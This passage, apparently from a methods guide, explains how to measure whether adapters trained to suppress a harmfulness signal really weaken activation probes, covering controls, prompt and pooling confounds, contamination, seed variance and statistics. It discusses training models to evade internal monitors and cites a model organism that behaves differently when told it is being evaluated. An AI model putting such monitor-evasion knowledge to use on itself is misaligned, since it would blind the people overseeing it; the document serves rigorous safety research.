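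Suppose the researcher finds 200 such features and calculates S − C for each, averaged over several training runs. The harmfulness feature's drop is unusual if only six of them fell by more than 0.30, but if 60 did, the suppression adapter damages features of this kind in general. The report should show all 200 changes, because large rises and falls could cancel out and leave an average near zero. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen dictionary to track changes during LoRA training. It averages the absolute change in each feature across tokens, so rises and falls within a single feature don't cancel out.

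The last check is whether the feature still affects behavior in the same way. The researcher adds the same amount of the feature's decoder direction to the activations in each arm and counts refusals. If refusals rise equally in the control and suppression arms, later layers still respond to the feature, and the lower reading means the model activates it less. If refusals rise only in the control arm, later layers in the suppression arm have changed how they use the feature, and its activation is no longer a good predictor of how the model will respond to harm.

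Galichin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Adding a direction built from 64 features selected in the chat model made it refuse about half of the harmless requests they tried. A direction built from features selected in the base model caused refusals less than 5% of the time. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) tests features in both the trained and base models. Disabling the features made the trained models generalize worse, and amplifying them improved the base models.

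This test needs its own controls, and random directions are too weak. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), pushing a Llama model strongly against selected features damaged 12.5% to 20.8% of its answers on unrelated tasks, but pushing it equally hard in a random direction damaged none. Real features make a fairer comparison. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) draws other features at random until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long as that of the features under test. The same method would work here, drawing from the 200 matched features.

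## Confounds in the prompts, the text and the test set

Two adapters with perfectly matched training can still give misleading readings, because errors also enter when the researcher runs test prompts and saves the activations. A different system prompt or a shorter answer can lower a probe's score without any change in how the model represents harm.

### Answers written by different models

A probe that reads the models' own answers gets different text in each arm. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the median output of Donnelly and colleagues' organism was 870 tokens, compared with 3,728 for the base model. The organism's answers were probably shorter because its training favoured transcripts with passages cut out. A suppression adapter trained on edited answers could also learn to produce shorter answers, and a score averaged over the whole answer would then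 cover quite different material in the two arms.

A two-by-two design separates the effect of the model that writes the text from the effect of the model that reads it. The researcher collects answers to the same requests from the control model and the suppression model, then runs both sets of answers through both models. The AUROCs in this example are invented.

| | Control model reads | Suppression model reads |
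|---|---|---|
| Control model's answers | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Suppression model's answers | 0.82 | 0.80 |

If each model reads only its own answers, the targeted effect is 0.80 − 0.91 = −0.11. Changing only the reader, along each row, lowers the AUROC by 0.04 and 0.02, or 0.03 on average. Changing only the text, down each column, lowers it by 0.09 and 0.07, or 0.08 on average. The two averages always add up to the full difference, so about three quarters of the apparent suppression comes from what the models wrote.

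A claim about the model's representations should rest on the −0.03. The full −0.11 matters for a monitor that checks the model's own answers. If the reader effects differ greatly between the two rows, the report should list all four cells, because an average would hide the difference.

Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) used one row of this design in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, a study of prompts that adapt a model to a task. They ran the original and the adapted model on the same answers, all written by the adapted model, so differences between the activations couldn't come from the answer text.

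The label "harmful" should describe the request, because a label based on the answer would depend on which model wrote it. Both models should have the same limit on answer length. A model may also process another model's answers unusually because it would never have written them, and a third set of answers, written by the base model, helps check for this. The simplest solution is to apply the probe to the prompt, before the answer begins, so that every arm processes the same text.

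### Prompt length and the chat template

The same request can reach each model inside a different prompt. Aleksandrov and colleagues show how much the surrounding text matters. They froze the weights of Gemma-2-2B's chat version and adapted it to label toxic online comments in three ways: rewriting the instruction, adding learned vectors to the input, and adding learned vectors to the attention part of every layer.

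Linear probes for the correct labels, fitted on activations under the original instruction, had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.83 on those activations. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrong labels. The same probes scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on activations under the adapted prompts. Refitting them brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.80.

A placebo had a similar effect, so the apparent drift may not come from learning the task. When the researchers padded the prompt to a matching length without optimizing it for the task, the original probes also transferred poorly, and the model did worse at labelling. The padding moved the activations less than any of the three adaptations did. After subtracting each condition's average, the padded activations at layer 18 had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the originals, compared with 0.16 to 0.70 for the adapted ones. Extra context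 alone can therefore make a probe fail, even when the weights are the same and the activations have moved little.

In a suppression study, the extra context often comes from the chat template, which is the fixed text and markers that software puts around a user's message. In three of the released updates that Shire and Kim tested, this text changed along with the weights. One update added a default system prompt, another reworded an existing one, and the third switched from raw text to a chat template. For these three, the study can't separate the effect of the new text from that of the new weights.

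A researcher can rule out differences in the input by saving the sequence of token IDs each model receives and checking that the sequences are identical. If the suppression adapter needs a special system prompt, the base model and the controls should get it too.

### Token position and pooling

A probe may read a single token or average over many, and this averaging is called pooling. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 2 on the probe, and each of the 60 tokens in the system prompt scores 0. The average over the request alone is 2, but the average over all 80 tokens is 0.5. Pooling only over the user's message avoids this dilution, although the system prompt can still influence the activations on those tokens.

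The choice can reverse a result. The table shows the false-alarm rate after four updates in Shire and Kim's study, divided by the rate before.

| Update | Average over the user's message | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, chat versions | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, chat versions | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2, base to first chat version | 5.87 | 0.53 |
| Mistral chat version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

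Only the first three updates changed the prompt text. Two of them raised false alarms when measured by one method and cut them roughly in half when measured by the other. The Mistral update left the prompt text unchanged, and both methods agree on its effect. Shire and Kim also chose a new layer and regularization strength for the last-token probes, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

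Results can differ even between neighbouring positions. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, the direction that Donnelly and colleagues built from 16 pairs of prompts predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.931 just before the model began to reason, but only 0.427 at the start of the reasoning. If a template adds one marker to the end of the prompt in one arm, "the last token" refers to different places in the two arms. The researcher should fix the position in advance, check that it falls on the same token everywhere, and repeat the main comparison at a second position.

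### Probes that detect format

The first word of the prompt also confounds the 0.931 on BBH. Every BBH prompt in that study begins with "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three sets of prompts, the direction scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, after matching the two sets for length. Another model rewrote the chat messages as benchmark-style questions, for instance with four answer options. The probes misclassified 94.5% of these as benchmark questions. Rewriting the messages in a formal tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probes were responding to the layout. When the training data included both layouts in both classes, this error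 rate fell to 7.2%.

The prompts for a harmfulness probe can have the same flaw if the harmful ones are short, direct questions and the harmless ones are long, chatty messages. Suppression training might then change how the model represents short questions, and the probe would show a weaker harmfulness signal. A matched control wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its reading would stay high.

The test set should include both harmful and harmless requests of every format and length. A simple text classifier shows how well the task can be done without the model. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens.

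### Test items in the training data

If a test prompt also appears in the suppression adapter's training data, the adapter may lower its score more than it would lower a new prompt's score. Suppose 8% of the harmful test prompts were in the training data and their scores fell by 1.0, while the other scores fell by 0.2. The average drop would be 0.26, almost a third more than the drop on new prompts.

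Shire and Kim checked for overlap between their training data and their prompt sets but missed some. Before training an adapter on HH-harmless, a dataset of conversations, they removed 7,598 examples whose prompt matched an item in the prompt sets word for word. They checked only the first user message in each conversation, but the adapter trained on whole conversations. After 400 steps, it had trained on 810 conversations with a matching item in a later user message. These contained 763 distinct items from the prompt sets, including 6.1% of the harmful test prompts and some of the prompts used to fit the probes.

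Their main result held after they removed a broader set of 826 items that also included looser matches. HH-harmless training still did more damage than general training at every number of steps, and so did training on PKU-SafeRLHF, which had no matching items. However, they had no measure of how many test prompts appeared in the training data in paraphrased form.

A matched control only partly corrects for test prompts that also appear in the training data. If both arms train on the same prompts and answers, any effect of having seen a test prompt before occurs in both. But the suppression adapter was also trained to weaken the signal on that prompt, and this extra effect remains in S − C.

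The researcher should search every message in the training data, including system prompts and answers, and ignore differences in case and spacing. To catch near-copies in some of their test data, Shire and Kim grouped prompts that shared many three-word sequences and kept each group on one side of the split. The same method works between training and test data, and it should cover the prompts used to fit the probe and set its threshold as well as the final test prompts. The researcher should remove any overlapping items from all arms, not only the one where they were found.

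### General loss of ability

S − C counts any extra damage from suppression training as a targeted effect. If the control model is more damaged, the comparison hides real suppression.

Ability tests should therefore cover every arm and more than one kind of ability. A knowledge test alone can understate how much ability a model loses in training. Donnelly and colleagues' organism lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU, but the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell by 7 points, from 90.6% to 83.5%.

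Scoring rules can also make a formatting change look like lost ability. Donnelly and colleagues deleted the section sign from answers before scoring them, so that the sign couldn't make a correct answer count as wrong. In Aleksandrov and colleagues' labelling task, the unadapted model scored 0.28 when its labels had to be in a prescribed order and 0.61 when the order didn't matter. Scoring answers both strictly and leniently is worthwhile, as is using the same system prompt and template as in the probe test.

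Ability tests can miss damage to internal states that doesn't affect the answers, so the off-target probes described earlier are still needed. If the suppression arm matches the control on both, general damage is unlikely to explain a large drop in the target reading.

### A trained property that appears only under some prompts

Some organisms show their trained property only in certain settings. The table gives the share of answers in which Donnelly and colleagues' organism printed the section sign. One system prompt said the model belonged to the fictional company's model family, and another added that it was being evaluated.

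| Test set | No added system prompt | Identity only | Identity and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

A researcher who tested only HarmBench with no added prompt would conclude that the training had failed. With the identity prompt, only 20 of the 400 HarmBench answers contain the sign, too few for a precise AUROC. On AgentHarm, the sign stayed rare even when the model had information about the evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the AgentHarm tasks have a very different format from the training data.

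A suppression adapter trained with one system prompt may likewise weaken the signal only when that prompt is present. Suppose the harmfulness probe gives these AUROCs:

| | Control | Suppression | Targeted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the training system prompt | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| Without it | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.02 |

Both effects are real. The first row shows that training weakened the signal in the setting it used, and the second shows that little of this effect carries over to ordinary use. Subtracting the control's value without the prompt (0.92) from the suppression model's value with it (0.80) would give −0.12, but that difference would include the effect of the prompt.

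Before interpreting a small S − C, the researcher should confirm that the suppression works on new prompts in the training format, then test every arm with the same set of system prompts. Without the first check, a result near zero could mean either that the adapter had no effect or that the test didn't trigger the suppression.

### Choosing the layer or probe after the fact

A researcher who tries many layers and reports the one with the largest drop will find an effect even when there is none. Suppose the true effect is zero and the measured S − C at each of 20 layers has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest apparent drop will then average 0.037. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces this bias, but trying several probes and token positions increases it.

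Shire and Kim avoided this by choosing each probe's layer on the original model, before measuring the updated one. For one update of Mistral's base model, the false-alarm rate was 1.01 times its old value at the chosen layer and 2.89 times at the worst layer. Choosing the worst layer afterwards would have made a stable probe appear to give nearly three times as many false alarms.

If a study picks its best method after seeing the results, it should do the same for the comparison model. Donnelly and colleagues did this for Activation Oracles, which are copies of the base model with a LoRA adapter trained to answer questions about activations. The best of 18 methods for reading the oracle's answer had a median AUROC of 0.632. With the adapter switched off, the same method scored 0.362, giving the adapter an advantage of 0.27. When they instead picked the best of the 18 methods for the model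 without the adapter, it scored 0.580, which reduced the advantage to 0.05.

Choosing the layer on the base model has a smaller drawback, which is that the winning layer probably scored well partly by luck on the prompts used for choosing. B measured on those prompts is therefore too high, and the drop from B to C overstates the drift. Measuring B on new prompts fixes this. S − C does not have this bias, because neither adapter was used to choose the layer.

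The report should also show S − C at every layer tested. A real effect often spans several neighbouring layers, so a large drop at a single layer needs confirmation from new training runs.

### Which confounds a matched control removes

| Confound | Does a matched control cancel it? | How the comparison can still go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model reads its own answers | Only if both arms' answers change in the same way | Longer answers in the control arm can widen the gap | Two-by-two design, or a probe that reads only the prompt |
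| Prompt length, template or system prompt | Yes, if all arms receive identical tokens | A prompt used in one arm only looks like suppression | Compare the token sequences |
| Token position and pooling | Partly, if all arms use the same tokens | A poorly chosen position can hide a real effect | Fix the position in advance and test a second one |
| Probe responds to format | Only for format changes that occur in both arms | A change in how the model represents format looks like a weaker harm signal | Use the same formats and lengths for both classes |
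| Test items in the training data | Partly, if both arms train on the same items | The suppression goal has acted directly on the test prompts | Search every message and remove matches from all arms |
| General loss of ability | Only the part that benign training also causes | A badly damaged control hides suppression | Ability tests and off-target probes in every arm |
| Property absent under the test prompt | No | S − C near zero looks like failed suppression | Confirm the property, then use the same prompts in all arms |
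| Layer or probe chosen afterwards | No | The largest gap also reflects random error in the control | Choose on the base model and show all layers |

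## How many training runs, and what they allow one to conclude

A researcher who has dealt with all of these confounds might train one adapter per arm and measure an AUROC of 0.80 with suppression and 0.91 with the control. On a large test set, that gap is real for those two adapters. But a random seed sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so two adapters trained with other seeds might score 0.86 and 0.88.

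Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, distinguish a recipe from a single trained model. A recipe is the base model, data, settings, software and everything else that determines the outcome of training, except the random draw. Each adapter is one sample from its recipe. A claim that suppression training weakens a signal is about the recipe, so supporting it requires several adapters. Even an auditor who cares about only one finished adapter needs several controls, because a single control gives one sample of generic drift.

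### More test prompts can't replace a second adapter

A measured AUROC can differ from the recipe's average because of luck in training or luck in the choice of test prompts. If the researcher tests k adapters on the same prompts, the standard error of their average is roughly

SE = √(σ²_run/k + σ²_prompt)

where σ_run is the standard deviation between adapters and σ_prompt is the uncertainty from the prompts. Suppose σ_run is 0.03. Near an AUROC of 0.80, 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts give a σ_prompt of about 0.01, so the standard error with one adapter is 0.032. Ten times as many prompts would lower it only to 0.030, while a second adapter would lower it to 0.023. Resampling the prompts, as a bootstrap does, estimates σ_prompt but gives no information about σ_run.

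The random seed used in training can easily change a score more than the choice of test questions does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained LoRA adapters to make models reason in Greek and tested them on 1,000 questions. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The choice of questions accounted for an uncertainty of about 3.4 points either way. Before this check, they had spent several weeks building five new training sets to raise the score, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds.

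A difference that is statistically significant across test items can still come from the choice of training seed. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), adding 348 training examples to 2,000 appeared to lower a model's error by 0.010, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.020. With three new seeds, the average error was between 0.040 and 0.041 at all four training sizes tested, so the improvement had come from the original seed.

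Probe readings also vary between runs. Duan trained the safety adapter with three seeds, and the median change in AUROC differed between them by up to 0.024, about two thirds of the median AUROC loss with LoRA (0.037). A study with one adapter per arm could therefore find a gap of 0.02 even if both arms used the same recipe. Duan's figure compares medians, so a single probe at one layer may vary even more.

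Shire and Kim compared safety training with general training using only one adapter for each dataset and training length, all trained with the same seed. After 25 steps, the threshold error with PKU-SafeRLHF was 5.8 times the error with Alpaca, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 9.6. The interval comes from splitting the benign prompts in 1,000 different ways. As Shire and Kim point out, it includes no variation between training runs, so a second PKU-SafeRLHF adapter could give a ratio outside it.

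If suppression training has a warm-up stage, each rerun should repeat that stage too. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.809, 0.810 and 0.815 for three seeds of a final training stage, but cautions that these figures don't measure variation over the whole pipeline, because all three runs started from the same partly trained model.

### How far apart reruns of one recipe end up

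Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, compared the effect of fine-tuning with the differences between reruns. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of function calling, using rank-16 adapters and 29 steps of ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then repeated the training with four new seeds.

To compare the models, they ran 500 snippets of general text through each one and read the last token's activations at layers 14 and 22 with dictionaries trained on the base model. They linked each feature at layer 14 to each feature at layer 22, with a stronger link if the two tended to be active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the share of links that only one of them has, out of all the links that appear in either.

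They called the range of distances between reruns the band. A run is outside the band if it is further from the base model than any two reruns are from each other. They repeated the measurement for DPO, the preference training described earlier, and for a short period of GRPO training, a reinforcement-learning method.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Runs outside the band |
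|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Two SFT reruns were more than half as far from each other as from the base model. A researcher who compared only one of them with the base would have attributed the whole distance to the recipe, although much of it depends on the seed. SFT still clearly has an effect of its own, since all four runs on Llama-3.1-8B were also outside their band, as were all 20 runs in a later repetition on Qwen.

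The DPO runs were at the edge of their band. After 29 steps, between zero and three of the four runs were outside it, depending on which of Chen and colleagues' five measures one uses. All 20 SFT runs were outside their band on all five measures.

The GRPO runs were no further from the base model than from each other, although training raised their accuracy at calling functions from 53% to about 89%. This doesn't prove that GRPO left the measured links unchanged, because all the runs could share a change that doesn't show up in the band. With ordinary distances, if each run moved equally far from the base in its own random direction, the runs would end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the base, so equal distances leave room for a common change. The GRPO band is also wider than it should be, because the runs had different lengths and one used a different reward.

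### When the GPU matters

Chen and colleagues first reported that none of the four DPO runs was outside the band after 12 steps, two were after 29, and all were after 60, which looked like an effect that grew with training. They later found that they had processed the base model on one type of GPU and most of the trained models on others. Processing the same base model on two GPU types gave results 0.037 apart, about the distance between two reruns. They recalculated everything on one type, which gave the counts in the table, and withdrew the claim.

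The hardware had much less effect on a probe. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two GPU types, and the activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold differed by at most 0.3% in relative terms. Chen and colleagues' measure was probably more sensitive because it keeps only the strongest links, so tiny numerical differences can change which links it includes. A linear probe has no such cutoff before its final threshold. TopK dictionaries also apply a cutoff, so their features may be more sensitive to hardware than probes are.

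Running every model on the same hardware and software avoids these differences. Running the same model on two machines with different hardware shows how much the hardware affects the chosen reading.

Fixing the seed doesn't make training repeatable either. Chen and colleagues ran DPO twice with the same seed, batches and type of GPU. The losses agreed for five steps and then diverged, probably because of rounding differences.

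### The smallest p-value that a few runs can give

Chen and colleagues also worked out how strong the evidence from a band can be. Suppose training changes the model no more than rerunning the recipe does, so that the base model behaves like one more run. The base and k runs are then k + 1 interchangeable models, any of which could be the outlier. The probability that the base is the outlier is at most 1/(k + 1), and some distributions reach that limit. The p-value (the chance of such a result if only luck were involved) therefore can't be guaranteed to be below 1/(k + 1), however far the base is from the runs.

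With four runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.20, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs. Counting the six pairwise distances between the four runs doesn't help, because each run appears in three of them, so the distances aren't independent. The calculation also assumes that the base model is interchangeable with the runs, which is questionable because every run starts from the base model and the base is not itself a run.

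The same limit applies to an auditor with one suppression adapter and k controls. If the suppression adapter were no different from the controls, it would have the lowest AUROC with probability 1/(k + 1), so the auditor needs 19 controls to reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

Training several adapters in both arms is much more efficient. If the arms don't differ, every way of dividing the runs between them is equally likely. With n₁ runs in one arm and n₂ in the other, the probability that all readings in one arm are above all readings in the other is at most

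2 · n₁! · n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

The factor 2 allows for either arm being the higher one. The table gives the smallest p-value for each design.

| Runs per arm | One recipe against the base | Two arms, completely separated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.008 |

With three training runs per arm, even perfect separation between the arms can't give a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. If the arms are equal in size, each needs at least four runs to get below it.

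Chen and colleagues used this test to compare SFT with DPO. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base model than all four DPO runs, which gives a p-value of 0.029. But the SFT runs also had a learning rate ten times as high, more training examples and a different dropout setting. The result is therefore evidence that the two recipes differ, but not that the training goal caused the difference. A suppression study has the same limitation if its arms are poorly matched.

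### Four runs against four

Suppose the frozen harmfulness probe gives these AUROCs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.7875 | 0.038 |
| Control | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.9025 | 0.017 |

The targeted effect S − C is −0.115. The suppression runs vary about twice as much as the controls, so the researcher should use Welch's method, which allows for unequal spreads. The standard error is

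√(0.038²/4 + 0.017²/4) = 0.021

Welch's formula gives 4.2 degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for the loss extends 2.73 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.06 to 0.17. The interval is wide, but even a loss of 0.06 would be substantial.

A permutation test does not assume that AUROCs follow a bell curve. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight readings as the suppression arm. The actual split gives that arm the lowest possible average, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The two-sided value is 2/70, or 0.029.

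The result is sensitive to a single run. If the third suppression adapter had scored 0.89 instead of 0.83, it would have exceeded one control, and the two-sided p-value would have doubled to 0.057. A researcher who expects some overlap should plan for more than four runs per arm and fix the number in advance, because adding runs until the p-value falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives.

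A mean can also hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. Choi and colleagues trained one hallucination detector repeatedly with different seeds. Most runs reached about 97% accuracy, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, several of them near chance. The mean lay between the two groups, where there were almost no runs. If a suppression recipe fails one time in five, there is a 41% chance that four runs will all succeed. The report should therefore show the result of every run, and any claim about how often suppression works needs many more than four runs.

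All eight readings use the same test prompts, so the interval covers new training runs but not new prompts. A second set of prompts is a good way to check whether the result holds beyond the first set. *Acceptance Cards*, a proposed standard for claims about safer fine-tuning, includes an audit in which improvements of 5 to 10 percentage points on 48 questions often shrank on 300 new ones. The audit also resampled whole questions, because 20 versions of one question aren't 20 independent observations. Rewordings of the same harmful request aren't independent either, so they should also be resampled as a group.

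### Sharing seeds between the arms

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends training two methods with the same set of seeds and comparing them pair by pair. In a suppression study, each suppression adapter and its control would start from the same weights and train on the same examples in the same order. If a seed increases drift in both arms, subtracting within each pair removes that part of the noise.

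Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula for n pairs:

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − (2/n) · Cov(S, C)

Cov(S, C) is the covariance between the two arms' readings across seeds. Pairing helps if this covariance is positive and hurts if it is negative. Sharma found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between two policies in a simulated economy. In that simulation, however, the seed also set the starting conditions and random events, so the result may not carry over to LoRA training. The rounding differences that Chen and colleagues found would also weaken the correlation between two adapters trained with the same seed.

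The example shows how much the correlation matters. The table analyses the same eight AUROCs in three ways.

| Analysis | 95% interval for the loss | Two-sided permutation p |
|---|---|---|
| Separate arms | 0.06 to 0.17 | 0.029 |
| Pairs in the order listed | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Pairs matched from highest to lowest | 0.08 to 0.15 | 0.125 |

In the order listed, the readings from the two arms have a correlation of −0.87, so pairing them widens the interval. Pairing them by rank instead, with the highest suppression reading matched to the highest control reading and so on down, makes the correlation nearly perfect and the interval narrow. But pairing is valid only between adapters that shared a seed, so the order can't be chosen after seeing the results.

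The permutation p-values are higher because the paired test only allows swaps within a pair. Four pairs allow 16 patterns, and in two of them all the differences have the same sign, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Reaching 0.05 takes six pairs. The paired interval also has fewer degrees of freedom, so with four pairs and equal spreads it is narrower than the unpaired one only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.4. With four runs per arm, independent seeds are therefore the better choice unless earlier runs have shown a strong correlation.

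### What different results support

Before the main runs, the researcher should set an equivalence margin, which is the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The margin should be based on how the probe will be used. For a monitor, it could be the largest loss of AUROC that would not cause it to miss noticeably more harmful requests. Suppose the margin is 0.03.

| 95% interval for S − C | Conclusion |
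|---|---|
| −0.17 to −0.06 | A targeted effect larger than the margin |
| −0.07 to −0.01 | A targeted effect, but possibly too small to matter |
| −0.07 to +0.05 | Inconclusive |
| −0.02 to +0.01 | No targeted effect as large as the margin |

The first two conclusions also depend on the other checks. The drop should be larger than the change in the off-target signals, persist when both arms use identical prompts, and appear in the comparison with the control named in the claim.

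The third row shows what the example would give with an average difference of only −0.01 and the same spreads. The interval includes zero, and many papers would report "no effect". But the interval also includes a loss of 0.07, more than twice the margin. A researcher with noisy or very few runs could get such a result from almost any adapter.

A claim of no targeted effect therefore needs an interval that lies entirely within the margin. Equivalence tests usually use the 90% interval, which is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With four runs per arm and the spreads from the example, that interval would extend about 0.04 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide for a margin of 0.03. With 16 runs per arm it would extend about 0.018, and an adapter with no targeted effect would pass the test roughly three times in four.

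Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the interval, because afterward they can always pick a margin just wide enough to contain it. Chen and colleagues set a margin in advance for a comparison of four GRPO runs at step 300. One run never reached that step, so they followed their plan and did not claim equivalence. They describe the GRPO results only as non-detections.

The measurement must also be able to detect an effect. When Chen and colleagues repeated theirs on function-calling prompts, it could detect only changes at least about three times as large as the one SFT had caused on general text. It didn't detect even the effect of SFT, so they drew no conclusion from it about GRPO. A suppression study can check its measurement by testing it on an adapter known to weaken the signal strongly.

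### A minimum design

A study that claims a targeted effect should train at least four suppression adapters and four controls of each type, all from the original model and with different seeds. With both of the controls recommended earlier (ordinary answers and a harmless concept), that makes at least 12 runs. If the claim requires a difference from both controls, each comparison can use the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If a difference from either would be enough, the researcher has two chances of a false positive and should halve the threshold to 0.025.

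Changing the seed should change everything that would vary in a genuine rerun. Chen and colleagues' first DPO runs all used the examples in the same order. When the researchers also shuffled the order, the standard deviation of the distances between reruns rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019. In their original SFT run, the seed controlled the data order but not the adapter's starting weights. The seed controls both only if it is set before the software creates the adapter.

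Four runs per arm are enough only for large effects. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number needed to detect a difference Δ with 90% probability:

n ≈ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The two arms in the example have a combined σ of about 0.029. Detecting a difference of 0.05 then takes eight runs per arm, and 0.03 takes about 20. The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers, and an estimate of σ from three or four pilot runs is itself rough.

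Before the main runs, the researcher should write down the main reading, layer, number of steps, equivalence margin and rule for excluding failed runs. Shire and Kim recorded their predictions beforehand and also reported the ones that failed. Of the 24 predictions they marked as failed, at least 16 had overestimated the effect.

### A reporting list for reviewers

Few published models come with this information. Choi and colleagues checked the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models and found results from more than one training run for only three. A reviewer of a suppression study should look for:

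- **Runs:** the number of adapters trained in each arm, including failed and discarded ones, and the exclusion rule.
- **Seeds:** what the seed controlled, whether the arms shared seeds, and whether every rerun started from the original model.
- **Individual readings:** the main reading for every adapter, as well as B and the averages C and S.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval for S − C, with a statement of whether it covers new training runs, new prompts or both.
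- **Control:** what the control adapters learned, and any training setting that differed between the arms.
- **Size of the change:** how far each arm moved the model on neutral text.
- **Other readings:** the off-target signals, the refit probe and the rates at the original threshold, for every arm.
- **Decisions made in advance:** the main reading, layer, number of runs and equivalence margin, with the date on which the researcher fixed them.
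- **Hardware and software:** the GPU type and software versions used to train each adapter and to save its activations.
- **Missing tests:** any check that nobody ran, marked as missing. *Acceptance Cards* uses separate labels for a test that nobody ran and a test that can't apply, and counts neither as a pass.
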